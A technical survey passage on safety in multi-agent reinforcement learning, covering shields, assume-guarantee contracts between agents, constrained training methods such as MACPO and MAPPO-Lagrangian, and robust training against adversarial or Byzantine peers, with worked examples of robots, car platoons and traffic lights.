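Critics object that filters are too restrictive. Xiao and colleagues say this of factored shields, and Guo and colleagues report that control-theoretic methods can lead to deadlocks among obstacles. Könighofer and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in the game Snake, where a very strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave its opponent time to win.

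In experiments, shields often reduce performance only slightly, and sometimes improve it. With a centralised shield, agents reached their targets faster on three of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' four maps, and shielded Snake players won more games. This makes sense where an accident also ends the task or reduces reward. Better designs can remove some of the remaining delay, as dynamic shields do at borders.

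However, most of this evidence comes from teams in which every agent obeys a filter, or from peers with a known pattern of behaviour. It is weak evidence of how restrictive a filter must be to withstand any peer. Pranger and Könighofer's experiment is encouraging, but their agent had enough room to go around the adversary. The warehouse has no way around, so the worst-case shield makes the aisle unreachable. Neither a better algorithm nor a more accurate map would change this, because the peer really could trap the robot.

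Restricting the peer would give the robot access to its whole workspace. If the peer never enters the crossing while the robot is in the aisle, the robot can get out even with the peer at "near", so it can safely make the trip whenever the peer starts at "far". However, the robot's safety then depends on the peer keeping to that restriction.

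## Contracts in which agents rely on each other's promises

A *contract* applies such restrictions to a whole team. It gives each agent a promise, which is a rule about that agent's behaviour rather than something the agent agrees to. Each agent's own shield enforces its promise by blocking actions that would break it. If every agent keeps its promise, the team meets the safety requirement.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper by Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, shows the benefit of such contracts in a small example. Two agents each pick 0 or 1 simultaneously, and the only unsafe outcome is both picking 1. The team does best when agent 1 picks 1 and agent 2 picks 0, written (1,0). Suppose the team earns 10 points for (1,0), 8 for (0,1) and 3 for (0,0).

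A shield that permits only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does must block action 1 for both agents, because the other agent might also pick 1. That leaves only (0,0), which earns the team 3 points per step. If agent 2 promises always to pick 0, agent 1's shield can permit action 1 again, and the team can earn 10 points per step.

Melcer and colleagues' separate lists of actions could also recover (1,0), but only if their algorithm happened to consider agent 1 first. Contracts make this choice explicit. A promise such as "hold the door until your teammate is through" can also cover a whole run, and a team can compare contracts by how much reward it can get under each.

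### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The proofs behind contracts use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, a technique from software verification. The notation $\langle A \rangle\, M\, \langle P \rangle$ means that any system that contains component $M$ and satisfies assumption $A$ also satisfies property $P$. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest rule for two components:

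$$\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle P \rangle \;\text{ and }\; \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; M_1 \text{ and } M_2 \text{ together satisfy } P$$

In the example, $A$ is "agent 2 always picks 0" and $P$ is "(1,1) never occurs". Agent 2 can keep $A$ whatever agent 1 does, so the proof can start from $A$.

When agents rely on each other's promises, there is no unconditional promise to reason from. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of nine traffic lights. Suppose each controller promises to keep its own queues short as long as the neighbouring controllers do the same. These promises don't guarantee that any queue is short. If every junction is overflowing, no controller's neighbours have kept their queues short, so no controller has broken its promise.

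One way to avoid circular reasoning is to put the agents in a fixed order and let each rely only on the promises of those before it. The other is induction over time, which *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) traces to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. This requires showing that every promise holds at the start and that, if all promises have held so far, each agent can keep its own for one more step. It follows that no promise is ever broken, because there can be no first breach.

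The argument needs promises that an agent breaks at a definite moment, such as "never enter the crossing". A promise to leave a loading bay eventually has no such moment, because the agent can always leave later. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games*, consider two factory robots that collect material from the same cell. Robot 1 cannot work if robot 2 stays in the cell forever, so it needs a promise that robot 2 will always leave again. If each robot promised to leave only on condition that the other did, both could stay put forever without breaking the contract. Anand and colleagues therefore require each robot $i$ to be able to achieve

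$$G_i \wedge (A_i \Rightarrow \Phi_i)$$

whatever the other robot does. Robot $i$ keeps its promise $G_i$ unconditionally, and completes its own task $\Phi_i$ if the other robot behaves as assumed in $A_i$. Their algorithm works out what each robot needs from the other, adds this to the other's requirements, and repeats until the demands are compatible. It finds a contract whenever the two tasks have a joint solution.

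This form also limits the damage from a broken promise. If robot 2 stops leaving the cell, robot 1 runs out of material but still has to keep its own promise. Under a contract of the form "if you keep yours, I keep mine", robot 2's breach would release robot 1 from its promise.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a fixed order. Their main example is a line of ten cars, numbered from back to front. Agents drive cars 1 to 9, and no agent controls the lead car. Every gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Each agent sees only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

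Car 1 can guarantee its gap without relying on other cars, but car 2 cannot, because car 1 might hit it from behind. A damaged car stops and can no longer control its gap. Car 2 therefore assumes that car 1 never hits it, which car 1's shield guarantees. Car 3 then assumes the same of the cars behind it, and so on up the line.

Each shield is quick to compute because it covers only one car's view. A centralised shield for a line of three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 metres, computing the centralised shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full ten-car problem, Brorholt and colleagues computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for every agent.

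Each policy's score was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, with lower being better. The best shielded policies scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. The best unshielded policy, trained with a penalty for safety violations, reduced the average gap to at most 19 metres but risked a crash. The safety guarantee therefore added roughly ten metres to the average gap.

The order also determines which cars remain safe if one car ignores its shield. In the proof, each car's guarantee depends on its own shield and the shields of the cars behind it. A foreign car in position 9 can therefore do anything the model allows without affecting the guarantees of cars 1 to 8. In position 1 it could hit car 2, and then no car in the line would have a guarantee. An operator should therefore put the least trusted agent last in the order, which here means at the front of the line. The lead car may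 also change its driving style freely, because the shields account for every acceleration in the model, however unlikely.

Contracts can also cover agents that have no safety requirement of their own. In a chemical plant with ten storage tanks, two supply consumers and must never run empty, but one of these two cannot guarantee this with its outside supplier alone. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have every tank promise not to run empty, starting with the three that depend only on outside suppliers. They chose these promises by hand, and call finding them "an art".

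### Certifying all the promises at once

Sometimes no order works because each agent needs something from the others. Adalat and colleagues use induction over time instead, and check the whole contract in one calculation:

1. They write each promise as a formula in a logic that can express rules such as "always" and "not until", but not "eventually".
2. They check that the promises together imply the safety requirement.
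3. A program turns each promise into an *automaton*, a small machine that reads the agent's history and enters a "bad" state as soon as nothing can repair a breach.
4. The program combines the environment's states with the automata's states. A state $x$ of this *product* records both where the agents are and how each promise stands.
5. It then deletes every product state from which the agents cannot be sure to keep all their promises.
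6. If the starting state survives, the contract is *certified*, and the program gives each agent a *mask*, the list of actions it may take in each surviving state.

The fifth step resembles the safety game behind an ordinary shield. Let $W_0$ contain all product states. Each round keeps the states that have no automaton in a bad state and for which some set of masks works:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, x : \text{no automaton is bad, and } \exists\, R^1, \dots, R^n\;\; \forall\, \mathbf{a} \in R^1 \times \dots \times R^n:\; \mathrm{next}(x, \mathbf{a}) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

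Here $R^i$ is a non-empty mask for agent $i$, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a joint action. As before, the calculation ends at a *fixed point*, when a round deletes nothing. Unlike the calculation for a worst-case shield, this one accounts only for peer actions that are in the peers' masks.

In the two-agent example, five of the nine possible pairs of masks exclude (1,1). The promise that agent 2 always picks 0 rules out two of these. The program then chooses the pair that permits the most actions, which lets agent 1 pick either number and agent 2 only 0.

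Adalat and colleagues prove that no agent ever breaks its promise, and that the team always meets the safety requirement, under these conditions:

- The promises together imply the requirement, and the run starts in a state that survived the calculation.
- At every step, every agent takes an action from its current mask.
- The model includes every next state that is really possible, and correctly identifies which facts about safety hold in it.
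- Each agent can work out its current mask from the contract and its own observations, without messages from the others.

The proof is the induction described above. The run starts in a surviving state, and every permitted joint action leads to another surviving state. The conditions don't involve rewards, learning algorithms or the probabilities with which agents choose permitted actions.

### Results on six tasks

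Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six tasks with 15 algorithm variants, three runs each. The table gives the number of learning agents, whether separate masks were available without a contract, and how many contracts the program tried and certified.

| Task | Safety requirement | Agents | Separate masks without a contract | Contracts tried | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays within limits | 2 | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
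| Flatland (trains) | No train gets into a deadlock | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No attempt to lift food fails | 2 | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (routing) | Reserved routes stay clear | 2 | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots don't block loaded ones | 2 | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 3 | No | 2 | 1 |

Where separate masks were available, contracts raised the team's reward close to that of a shielded team under central control. In Connector, separate masks don't exist because an agent cannot force a teammate to stay off the route the agent has reserved. A contract solves this by having the teammate promise to respect the reservation.

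In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. Unless the holders promise to stay, they could step off at any time and cut off the runner's way back. The researchers compared the contract with a cautious mask that kept the runner out of the doorways altogether. The runner could never reach the goal under this mask, so a contract was bound to do better.

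Each task has only two or three learning agents. The product contains the states of all the agents, so it grows exponentially with their number. By contrast, Brorholt and colleagues' ordered method handled nine agents in seconds. Training with contracts took no longer than training with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to find and certify the contracts. Every agent obeyed its mask, so the results don't show how a team copes with an agent that doesn't.

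### Why contracts change only between episodes

The agents can choose between certified contracts while they learn, using a *bandit* algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly picks those that have given the best results. It runs each contract for five or ten episodes, records the team's average return, and gives recent results more weight because the agents are still learning. A stricter contract can be better than a more permissive one. In the two-agent example, adding the requirement that agent 1 always pick 1 leaves only (1,0), so the agents have nothing left to learn.

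The safety proof covers a change of contract only when the environment resets between episodes. One reason is that all agents have to switch at the same time. Suppose they switch from "agent 2 always picks 0" to "agent 1 always picks 0", and agent 2 switches one step early. For that step, agent 1's mask comes from the old contract and agent 2's from the new one. Both masks permit 1, so (1,1) can occur although both contracts are certified.

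The other reason is that certification covers only runs from the starting states. If the runner is already past a door when a new contract releases the holder, the new contract may have no safe mask for the runner's position. A mid-episode switch would be sound if all agents switched contracts at the same instant and the current state had survived the new contract's calculation, but someone would have to check both conditions. A warehouse that runs around the clock has no natural resets, so its operator would have to send the robots back to approved starting positions before each change.

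### Promises that hold with some probability

The contracts so far must hold on every run. Kazemi and colleagues' assume-guarantee reinforcement learning uses probabilities instead. Each agent trains separately against a simulated opponent, which chooses the worst behaviour for the neighbours that still satisfies the assumption about them. Let $v_1$ be the probability that agent 1 meets its own specification in this worst case, and $v_2$ the same for agent 2. Kazemi and colleagues prove that

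$$\Pr(\text{both specifications hold}) \ge v_1 \cdot v_2$$

and state that the result extends to larger networks. To achieve this bound, agents must be able to observe how far their neighbours have got with their specifications, though not their exact states. Without this information, each agent has to allow for its neighbour being in any state, and the bound is lower.

The specification for the nine traffic lights was to keep at most 20 cars waiting at each junction throughout 100 time steps. If each controller met this with a worst-case probability of 0.99, the bound for the whole network would be $0.99^9 \approx 0.91$. If the city replaced one controller with one whose worst-case probability was 0.90, the bound would fall to about 0.83. A weaker controller therefore lowers the guarantee without voiding it, but the city would need to know its worst-case probability to calculate the new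 bound.

Large networks need very reliable agents. In another experiment, sixteen rooms in a ring had to keep their temperatures between 17 and 23 degrees. Guaranteeing a 90% probability of success for the whole building would require about 99.3% for each room. Kazemi and colleagues used neural networks for both this task and the traffic lights. The bound applies to exact worst-case probabilities, which a neural network only estimates. Their reported success rates come from simulations in which every neighbour used the trained policy, so these rates do not measure worst-case performance.

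### People and machines that don't follow the plan

A mask that blocks forbidden actions can't be applied to a person, so researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems have developed methods that leave the other party as much freedom as possible. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that computes one set of rules for a robot and another for a person who shares its workspace. The person's rules allow every behaviour that would let the robot do its task. If the person follows them, any strategy that the robot's own rules allow will succeed.

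The robot picks at random among its permitted actions, so if the person blocks one approach, the robot eventually tries another. It also tracks how often the person breaks the rules and asks for cooperation when the rate exceeds a threshold. It always warns the person against any available action that would make its task impossible.

Gitelson and colleagues tested this in the cooking game *Overcooked* with a simulated person. When both cooks had the same recipe, the robot adapted without making any requests. When no soup could satisfy both recipes, a threshold of 7% led them to take turns, and about half the soups matched each recipe. The guarantee still depends on the person eventually doing as the robot asks. A delay does little harm in cooking, but where agents can collide, the request may come too late to help.

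*Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (Schweppe and Schmuck, 2025) describes a robot controller that tries to predict what the other agent is about to do. At each moment, the controller lists the moves the other agent might be making, estimates the probability of each from that agent's motion, and computes a plan with one branch per move. All the branches start with the same movements, so the robot can wait to choose between them until the other agent's intention is clear.

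In one experiment, a robot had to enter a region it was not allowed to share with another robot. The other robot entered the region after 12 seconds and left after 25. A simpler controller drove the first robot straight in, so both robots were in the region together. The new controller anticipated the other robot's move and sent the first robot to a neighbouring region, from which it could request that the other robot leave.

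This controller also relies on the other robot's promise to leave when asked. It activates a safety constraint only when the estimated probability that the constraint will be needed exceeds a threshold. It may therefore ignore an unlikely move until the other agent starts to make it, which a hostile agent could exploit. Schweppe and Schmuck list uncertainty about other agents' dynamics and objectives as future work.

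### When an agent breaks its promise

Suppose the two agents are using the contract in which agent 2 always picks 0. Agent 1 picks 1, which its mask permits, but agent 2 breaks the contract and also picks 1. The result is (1,1), the one unsafe outcome, even though agent 1 followed its mask. Agent 1 could not have reacted, because the agents choose simultaneously.

The proof is still correct, but it assumes that every agent acts within its mask, which is no longer true. If agent 2 breaks its promise with an independent 1% probability at each step and agent 1 always picks 1, the probability of an unsafe outcome within 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. Under the cautious masks that allow only (0,0), agent 1 would have been safe whatever agent 2 did.

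A breach can cause a problem later even if the immediate outcome is safe. Suppose agent 1 had picked 0, giving the safe outcome (0,1). The automaton for agent 2's promise would still have entered its bad state, which it can never leave. Masks exist only for the states that the calculation kept, and it removed this one, so agent 1 would no longer have a valid mask.

The guarantee covers a peer that keeps learning, as long as its mask works. The peer may change its policy at every step, explore at random or even try to cause an accident, because every combination of actions that the masks permit is safe. The guarantee also covers a replacement that can perform the same actions and uses the same masks.

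The guarantee does not cover a foreign machine without a mask, an additional agent, a peer with worn brakes, or a peer whose faulty sensor may make it apply the mask for the wrong state. If a peer breaks down and stops moving, the guarantee holds only if its mask permits standing still. For example, a door holder that freezes on its plate keeps its promise, but an empty warehouse robot that freezes in front of a loaded one breaks it.

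### Monitoring, fallbacks and fewer assumptions

The automata already detect broken promises, so monitoring takes little extra work if someone can observe the peer's behaviour. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to respond to a broken promise, although their method treats everything outside the agent as its environment. When a monitor finds that an assumption has failed, the system pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield can meet the original requirements under the weaker assumption, the system weakens the requirements too.

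In the two-agent example, the repair would drop the assumption that agent 2 always picks 0. Agent 1 could then pick only 0, and the original safety requirement would still hold from then on. One of Georgescu and colleagues' examples is harder to repair. A mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, and the engineers assumed that these conditions never occur together. When they do, no action meets both requirements, so the system has to weaken one requirement. A person should probably choose which one, since one option risks a flood and the other an explosion.

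Monitoring protects the team only if the breach comes before the harm, but when (1,1) occurs, the breach and the accident are the same event. Pausing may also be unsafe, for example when a car is in the middle of a line of traffic.

Engineers could prepare a fallback mask for agent 1 to use as soon as a peer breaks its promise. As with backup constraints, this works after every possible breach only if agent 1 always has a safe retreat. A worst-case shield blocks only actions that would leave agent 1 without one, so a contract with a completely reliable fallback permits no action that the shield would block.

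A fallback can still help with milder failures. If the peer in the warehouse drives onto the crossing by mistake and stops there, the robot in the aisle can stay where it is until someone moves the peer. Engineers can check a fallback against a list of such failures, which gives the agent a guarantee for the failures on the list. A fallback can also stop a single breach from causing a series of accidents.

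The remaining option is to rely on fewer promises. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) gives an efficient algorithm for computing assumptions that are sufficient for an agent to succeed and leave its environment as free as possible. A promise with fewer restrictions gives a peer fewer ways to break it. A physical barrier can also sometimes replace a promise. For example, a gate can keep the peer off the crossing while the robot is in the aisle.

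Engineers can also choose whose promises to rely on. Adalat and colleagues' bandit ranks contracts only by the team's return, so in the two-agent example it would favour the contract that relies on agent 2, even if agent 2 were less reliable than agent 1. The opposite contract, in which agent 1 always picks 0, earns 8 points per step instead of 10 but stays safe whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 would break its promise in 1% of steps, relying on it earns about 200 extra points for each accident. That is worthwhile only if an accident loses the team fewer points than that, and the team can't rely on agent 2 if it must never have an accident.

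## Training with cost limits against worst-case peers

Assigning a cost to accidents, as in the choice between those two contracts, can also guide learning. Shields and contracts restrict agents' actions, whereas constrained training teaches agents policies whose expected cost stays within a limit. It therefore needs neither a verified model nor a filter at run time, but its protection depends on which peers the agents met in training.

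The usual starting point is the constrained Markov game, in which a team solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every agent } i$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the team's expected discounted reward under the joint policy $\pi$, $J_i(\pi)$ is agent $i$'s expected discounted cost, and $d_i$ is the limit on that cost. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) proposed two algorithms for this problem, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO.

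### A price on cost

MAPPO-Lagrangian gives cost a price $\lambda$, which mathematicians call a Lagrange multiplier. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, write the general method for a single cost $J_C$ that the whole team shares, with limit $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

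The agents adjust their policies to increase $\mathcal{L}$. After each update, the algorithm raises the Lagrange multiplier if the cost is over the limit and lowers it otherwise, with step size $\eta$.

Suppose the crossing robot may have at most 0.1 expected collisions per run, without discounting, and its peer yields with probability 0.95. At each of the ten crossings, driving straight across saves time worth 1 point and adds 0.05 expected collisions, or 0.5 per run. The robot drives straight while $0.05\lambda$ is below 1, which means while the penalty per collision, $\lambda$, is below 20. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the step size $\eta$ is 5, each update raises $\lambda$ by 5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 2, and the robot starts to wait after ten updates. With 100 runs per update, the peer has by then failed to yield about 500 times, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

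The price then hovers around 20. While the robot waits at every crossing, its cost is 0 and the price falls by 0.5 per update. When the price drops below 20, the robot drives straight for one update and the price rises by 2. The robot therefore drives straight in one update out of five, and its average cost is exactly 0.1. But the policy that drives straight has five times the permitted cost, and an engineer who stops training at that update will deploy it.

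The Lagrange multiplier affects the policy only during training. If the peer yields with probability 0.99 during training, driving straight at all ten crossings has an expected cost of 0.1, which is within the limit, so the multiplier doesn't need to rise and the robot learns to drive straight. If the peer's probability of yielding later drops to 0.95, the expected cost rises to 0.5, but the trained policy still drives straight. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that MAPPO-Lagrangian does not guarantee hard safety constraints even when peers don't change.

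### Updating one agent at a time

MACPO, short for multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, builds the limit into each update. In every round the agents update in random order, and each one takes into account the updates that others have already made. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on attacks against such systems, gives the problem that each agent solves in this form:

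$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the agent's policy parameters, $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $e$ is the current cost minus the limit. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the agent's action probabilities. The last condition keeps the step small, because the gradients are accurate only near the current policy. If no permitted step brings the cost within the limit, the agent takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

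Gu and colleagues state a theorem for an idealised version that calculates every quantity exactly: each joint policy in the sequence meets all the limits, and the reward never falls. The theorem relies on a bound on how much agent $i$'s cost can rise when the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J_i(\bar\pi) \le J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h)$$

The term $L_i$ estimates the effect of agent $i$'s own change. $D$ measures how far each agent's action probabilities have moved, and $\nu_i$ is proportional to the largest effect any of agent $i$'s own actions can have on its cost. Such a bound would be useful when peers change, because it would limit the damage a given change can do.

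The bound fails for the crossing robot. Suppose the robot can only drive straight. It then has no choice that could affect its cost, so $L_i$ and $\nu_i$ are both zero. The bound implies that the robot's cost cannot rise when the peer changes, yet it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the yield probability drops from 0.99 to 0.95. The bound omits the direct effect of the peer's actions on the situations the robot ends up in. The theorem's safety claim leaves out the same effect whenever one agent's update raises another's cost. A cost that all agents share would avoid this problem, provided each agent accounts for its own effect on that cost.

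Even a repaired theorem would cover only the joint policies that occur in training. Each limit applies to $J_i(\pi)$, which depends on the peers' policies, so a peer with a different policy creates a joint policy that nobody has checked. The guarantee is weaker still in practice because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, sampling errors and approximations prevent MACPO's updates from guaranteeing that every run meets the constraint.

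### How well the limits hold in tests

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts belong to different agents, such as an ant with several agents controlling its legs. The robots had to move without crashing into unsafe areas. Over five training runs per task, both algorithms soon brought the cost close to zero, even from unsafe initial policies, while algorithms without a limit kept violating it. On every task, however, an algorithm that ignores safety earned at least as much reward as these two. The experiments did not test a change in a peer, which here would be a jammed leg.

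The algorithms did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests, where three robots push a shared package around an obstacle. The table gives the percentages of episodes in which the package reached its goal, in which it never touched the obstacle, and in which it did both. MAPPO is a standard algorithm without a cost limit.

| Algorithm | Reached goal | No contact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
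| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

When the package hits an obstacle, all three robots receive the same cost, although perhaps only one of them should have pushed in another direction. SafeDiSTL uses the simulator's equations to calculate how strongly each robot's actions affect the collision and divides the cost accordingly. Contact still occurred in 18% of episodes with one obstacle and about 83% with three, even though the robots were working with the teammates they had trained with.

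### Larger teams

Two methods from 2025 make constrained training practical for larger teams. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) gave each agent a graph neural network, which can process messages from any number of neighbours. They trained the agents to reach their goals with at most one expected collision per agent per episode. In tests with nine agents, the cost was 7.00 per episode, compared with 38.20 for a version of MACPO. These are presumably team totals, because Du and colleagues count 7.00 as within the limit.

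They also tested the policy trained with three agents in teams of up to 96, without further training. The success rate stayed above 90%, and each agent had fewer than five collisions per episode. The episodes were longer than in the original tests, but a figure just under five would still be well over the limit of one set in training. A policy can therefore keep working as the team grows without staying within its cost limit. All the agents used the same policy, so the test changed the number of peers but not their behaviour.

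In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a central learner. Each agent uses information only from a surrounding neighbourhood. It exchanges policy parameters and penalty weights, which enforce the cost limits, only with its immediate neighbours. They prove that learning approaches a stationary point, where small changes to policies or penalty weights bring almost no improvement. The limits hold approximately there, except for an agent whose penalty weight has reached the algorithm's maximum. This design makes agents more dependent on their peers, because each policy takes the neighbours' parameters as inputs. A replacement agent from another supplier might not have compatible parameters to send.

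### The worst case over environments and peers

To protect an agent from peers it has not met, training can look for the worst case in a set. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of possible environments and $B$ for the peer assumption, the robust constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi_i}\; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U},\; \pi_{-i} \in B} J_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{T \in \mathcal{U},\; \pi_{-i} \in B} J_C \le d$$

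Keeping separate sets of possible environments and possible peer behaviours allows the peer to do anything while the physics stays close to the estimate. Suppose an engineer instead uses one set for their combined effect, which is all the agent experiences, and lets every transition probability differ from its estimate by up to 0.04, as in the interval models that some model checkers can analyse. This covers a peer whose probability of yielding drops from 0.99 to 0.95, but not one that stops yielding altogether. To cover that peer, the engineer would have to allow a difference of 0.99, which would also let the robot's own brakes fail almost every time.

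Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, point out that peers react to what the agent does. If a car merges aggressively, other drivers may block it, and if it hesitates, they may speed up to close the gap. A fixed set of small deviations from a typical environment does not capture these reactions. Ganguly et al. therefore model everything outside the agent's control as an adversary with its own policy.

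### When two different peers are the worst

In the robust problem, the peer behaviour that minimises reward may differ from the one that maximises cost. Suppose a peer can either park on the crossing or ram the robot. If it parks, the robot earns 2 points and has no collisions. If it rams the robot, the robot earns 8 points, because it loses less time, but has 0.5 expected collisions.

Training with a price and a single adversary can miss the dangerous peer. With a limit of 0.1, the adversary compares the following values and picks the lower one:

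$$\text{park: } 2 + 0.1\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{ram: } 8 - 0.4\lambda$$

As long as the penalty weight is below 12, the adversary parks. The algorithm then measures a cost of zero and lowers the weight further, so the robot never trains against ramming.

Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RHC-UCRL, avoids this by charging only for cost above the limit, at a fixed, high price. They state the problem in terms of a safety score that must stay above a threshold. In terms of cost, it becomes

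$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\bar\pi}\; \Big( J_R(\pi,\bar\pi) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\pi,\bar\pi) - d\big]_+ \Big)$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the adversary's policy and $[x]_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 100$, parking still gives 2, but ramming gives 8 − 100 × 0.4 = −32, so the adversary rams and the robot has to deal with it. Once a policy is safe against every adversary, the penalty disappears and the adversary attacks only the reward. The price must be high enough, though. In this example, the adversary would still park at any price below 15.

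RHC-UCRL also has to learn how the environment works. It repeats these steps:

1. It fits several neural networks to the data so far. Where they disagree, more data would help.
2. It chooses the agent's policy for the worst adversary, but in the most favourable environment that the data still allow. This optimism encourages exploration.
3. It chooses the adversary's policy to do the most harm in the least favourable environment that the data allow.
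4. It runs the two policies against each other for an episode and adds the results to the data.

### What the bounds promise

Ganguly and colleagues measure two totals over $T$ episodes. The *regret* $R_T$ adds up how far each policy's worst-case reward falls short of the best safe policy's. The *violation* $V_T$ adds up the cost above the limit:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J_C(\pi_t, \bar\pi_t) - d\big]_+$$

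Safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones in this sum. If they could, the total for the crossing robot whose penalty weight hovered around 20 would be zero. Instead, every fifth policy adds 0.4.

With high probability, the two totals satisfy

$$R_T = O\big(K\,(L_r + \lambda L_u)\big), \qquad V_T = O\big(K\,(1+\alpha)\,L_u\big), \qquad \text{with } K = H\,(C\beta_T)^{H}\,\sqrt{H\,\Gamma_T\,T}$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the environment is to learn. $L_r$, $L_u$ and $C$ depend on how abruptly rewards, safety scores, dynamics and policies can change, and $\alpha$ accounts for violations that remain because the penalty is finite. If the environment is easy enough to learn, total regret and total violation grow more slowly than $T$, so their averages per episode approach zero.

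The bounds depend on several assumptions. Dynamics, policies, rewards and safety scores must change smoothly, and extreme noise must be rare. The agent must know the reward and safety functions, and every episode must start in the same state. The confidence intervals must contain the true dynamics. There must also be a policy that is safe against every adversary in the set, because the proof compares the agent with such a policy.

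Progress towards safety can be very slow under these bounds. In the proof, the tolerated violation per episode shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$, while the regret bound grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda = T^{\kappa}$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. With $\kappa = 1/4$, and ignoring the terms for learning the environment, total regret and total violation can both grow as fast as $T^{3/4}$. Cutting the bound on average violation to a tenth then takes 10,000 times as many episodes. The factor $C^H$ also loosens the bound for long tasks. If $C$ is 2 and an episode has 20 steps, it multiplies the bound by about a million.

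$V_T$ also counts violations only against the adversaries the algorithm played during training, so it does not directly limit the cost of the final policy against the worst peer in the set. The violations it counts are real accidents if the agent learns outside a simulator.

The experiments used two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, with an adversary that disturbs the motion. On the cart, RHC-UCRL kept the cost below its limit of 30, while a robust algorithm without a cost limit exceeded 30 after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. On the pendulum, RHC-UCRL also stayed safe but earned less reward than the algorithm without a limit. Both results show safety against a disturbance, not against a separate robot with its own body and goals.

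### Training with unreliable teammates

Most work on robust teams aims to protect reward. In 2020, Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied robust Markov games, in which agents prepare for the worst model in a set but still expect each other to play an equilibrium. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, class that work as robustness to uncertain rewards. They study a more direct threat, Byzantine failures, in which an agent can fail in any way and the others do not know which one has failed.

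In this method, each agent has a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, that stays fixed for the whole episode. At most one agent is hostile, and it learns to do as much damage as possible. Each cooperative agent uses its own observations to estimate the probability that each teammate is hostile, and its policy uses these estimates. It can then cooperate closely with teammates that seem reliable and be careful around any that seems hostile.

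Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, in the long run, this does at least as well as a policy that relies only on initial probabilities. The proof assumes that the estimates eventually settle on the true types, but a hostile agent can delay that by behaving well. Suppose the crossing robot starts with a 10% belief that its peer is hostile and assumes that hostile peers yield half the time. If a hostile peer yields at the first nine crossings and attacks at the tenth, the robot's belief will have fallen to about 0.02% before the attack. Training against a learning adversary can prepare the robot for such tricks, but only those the adversary discovers.

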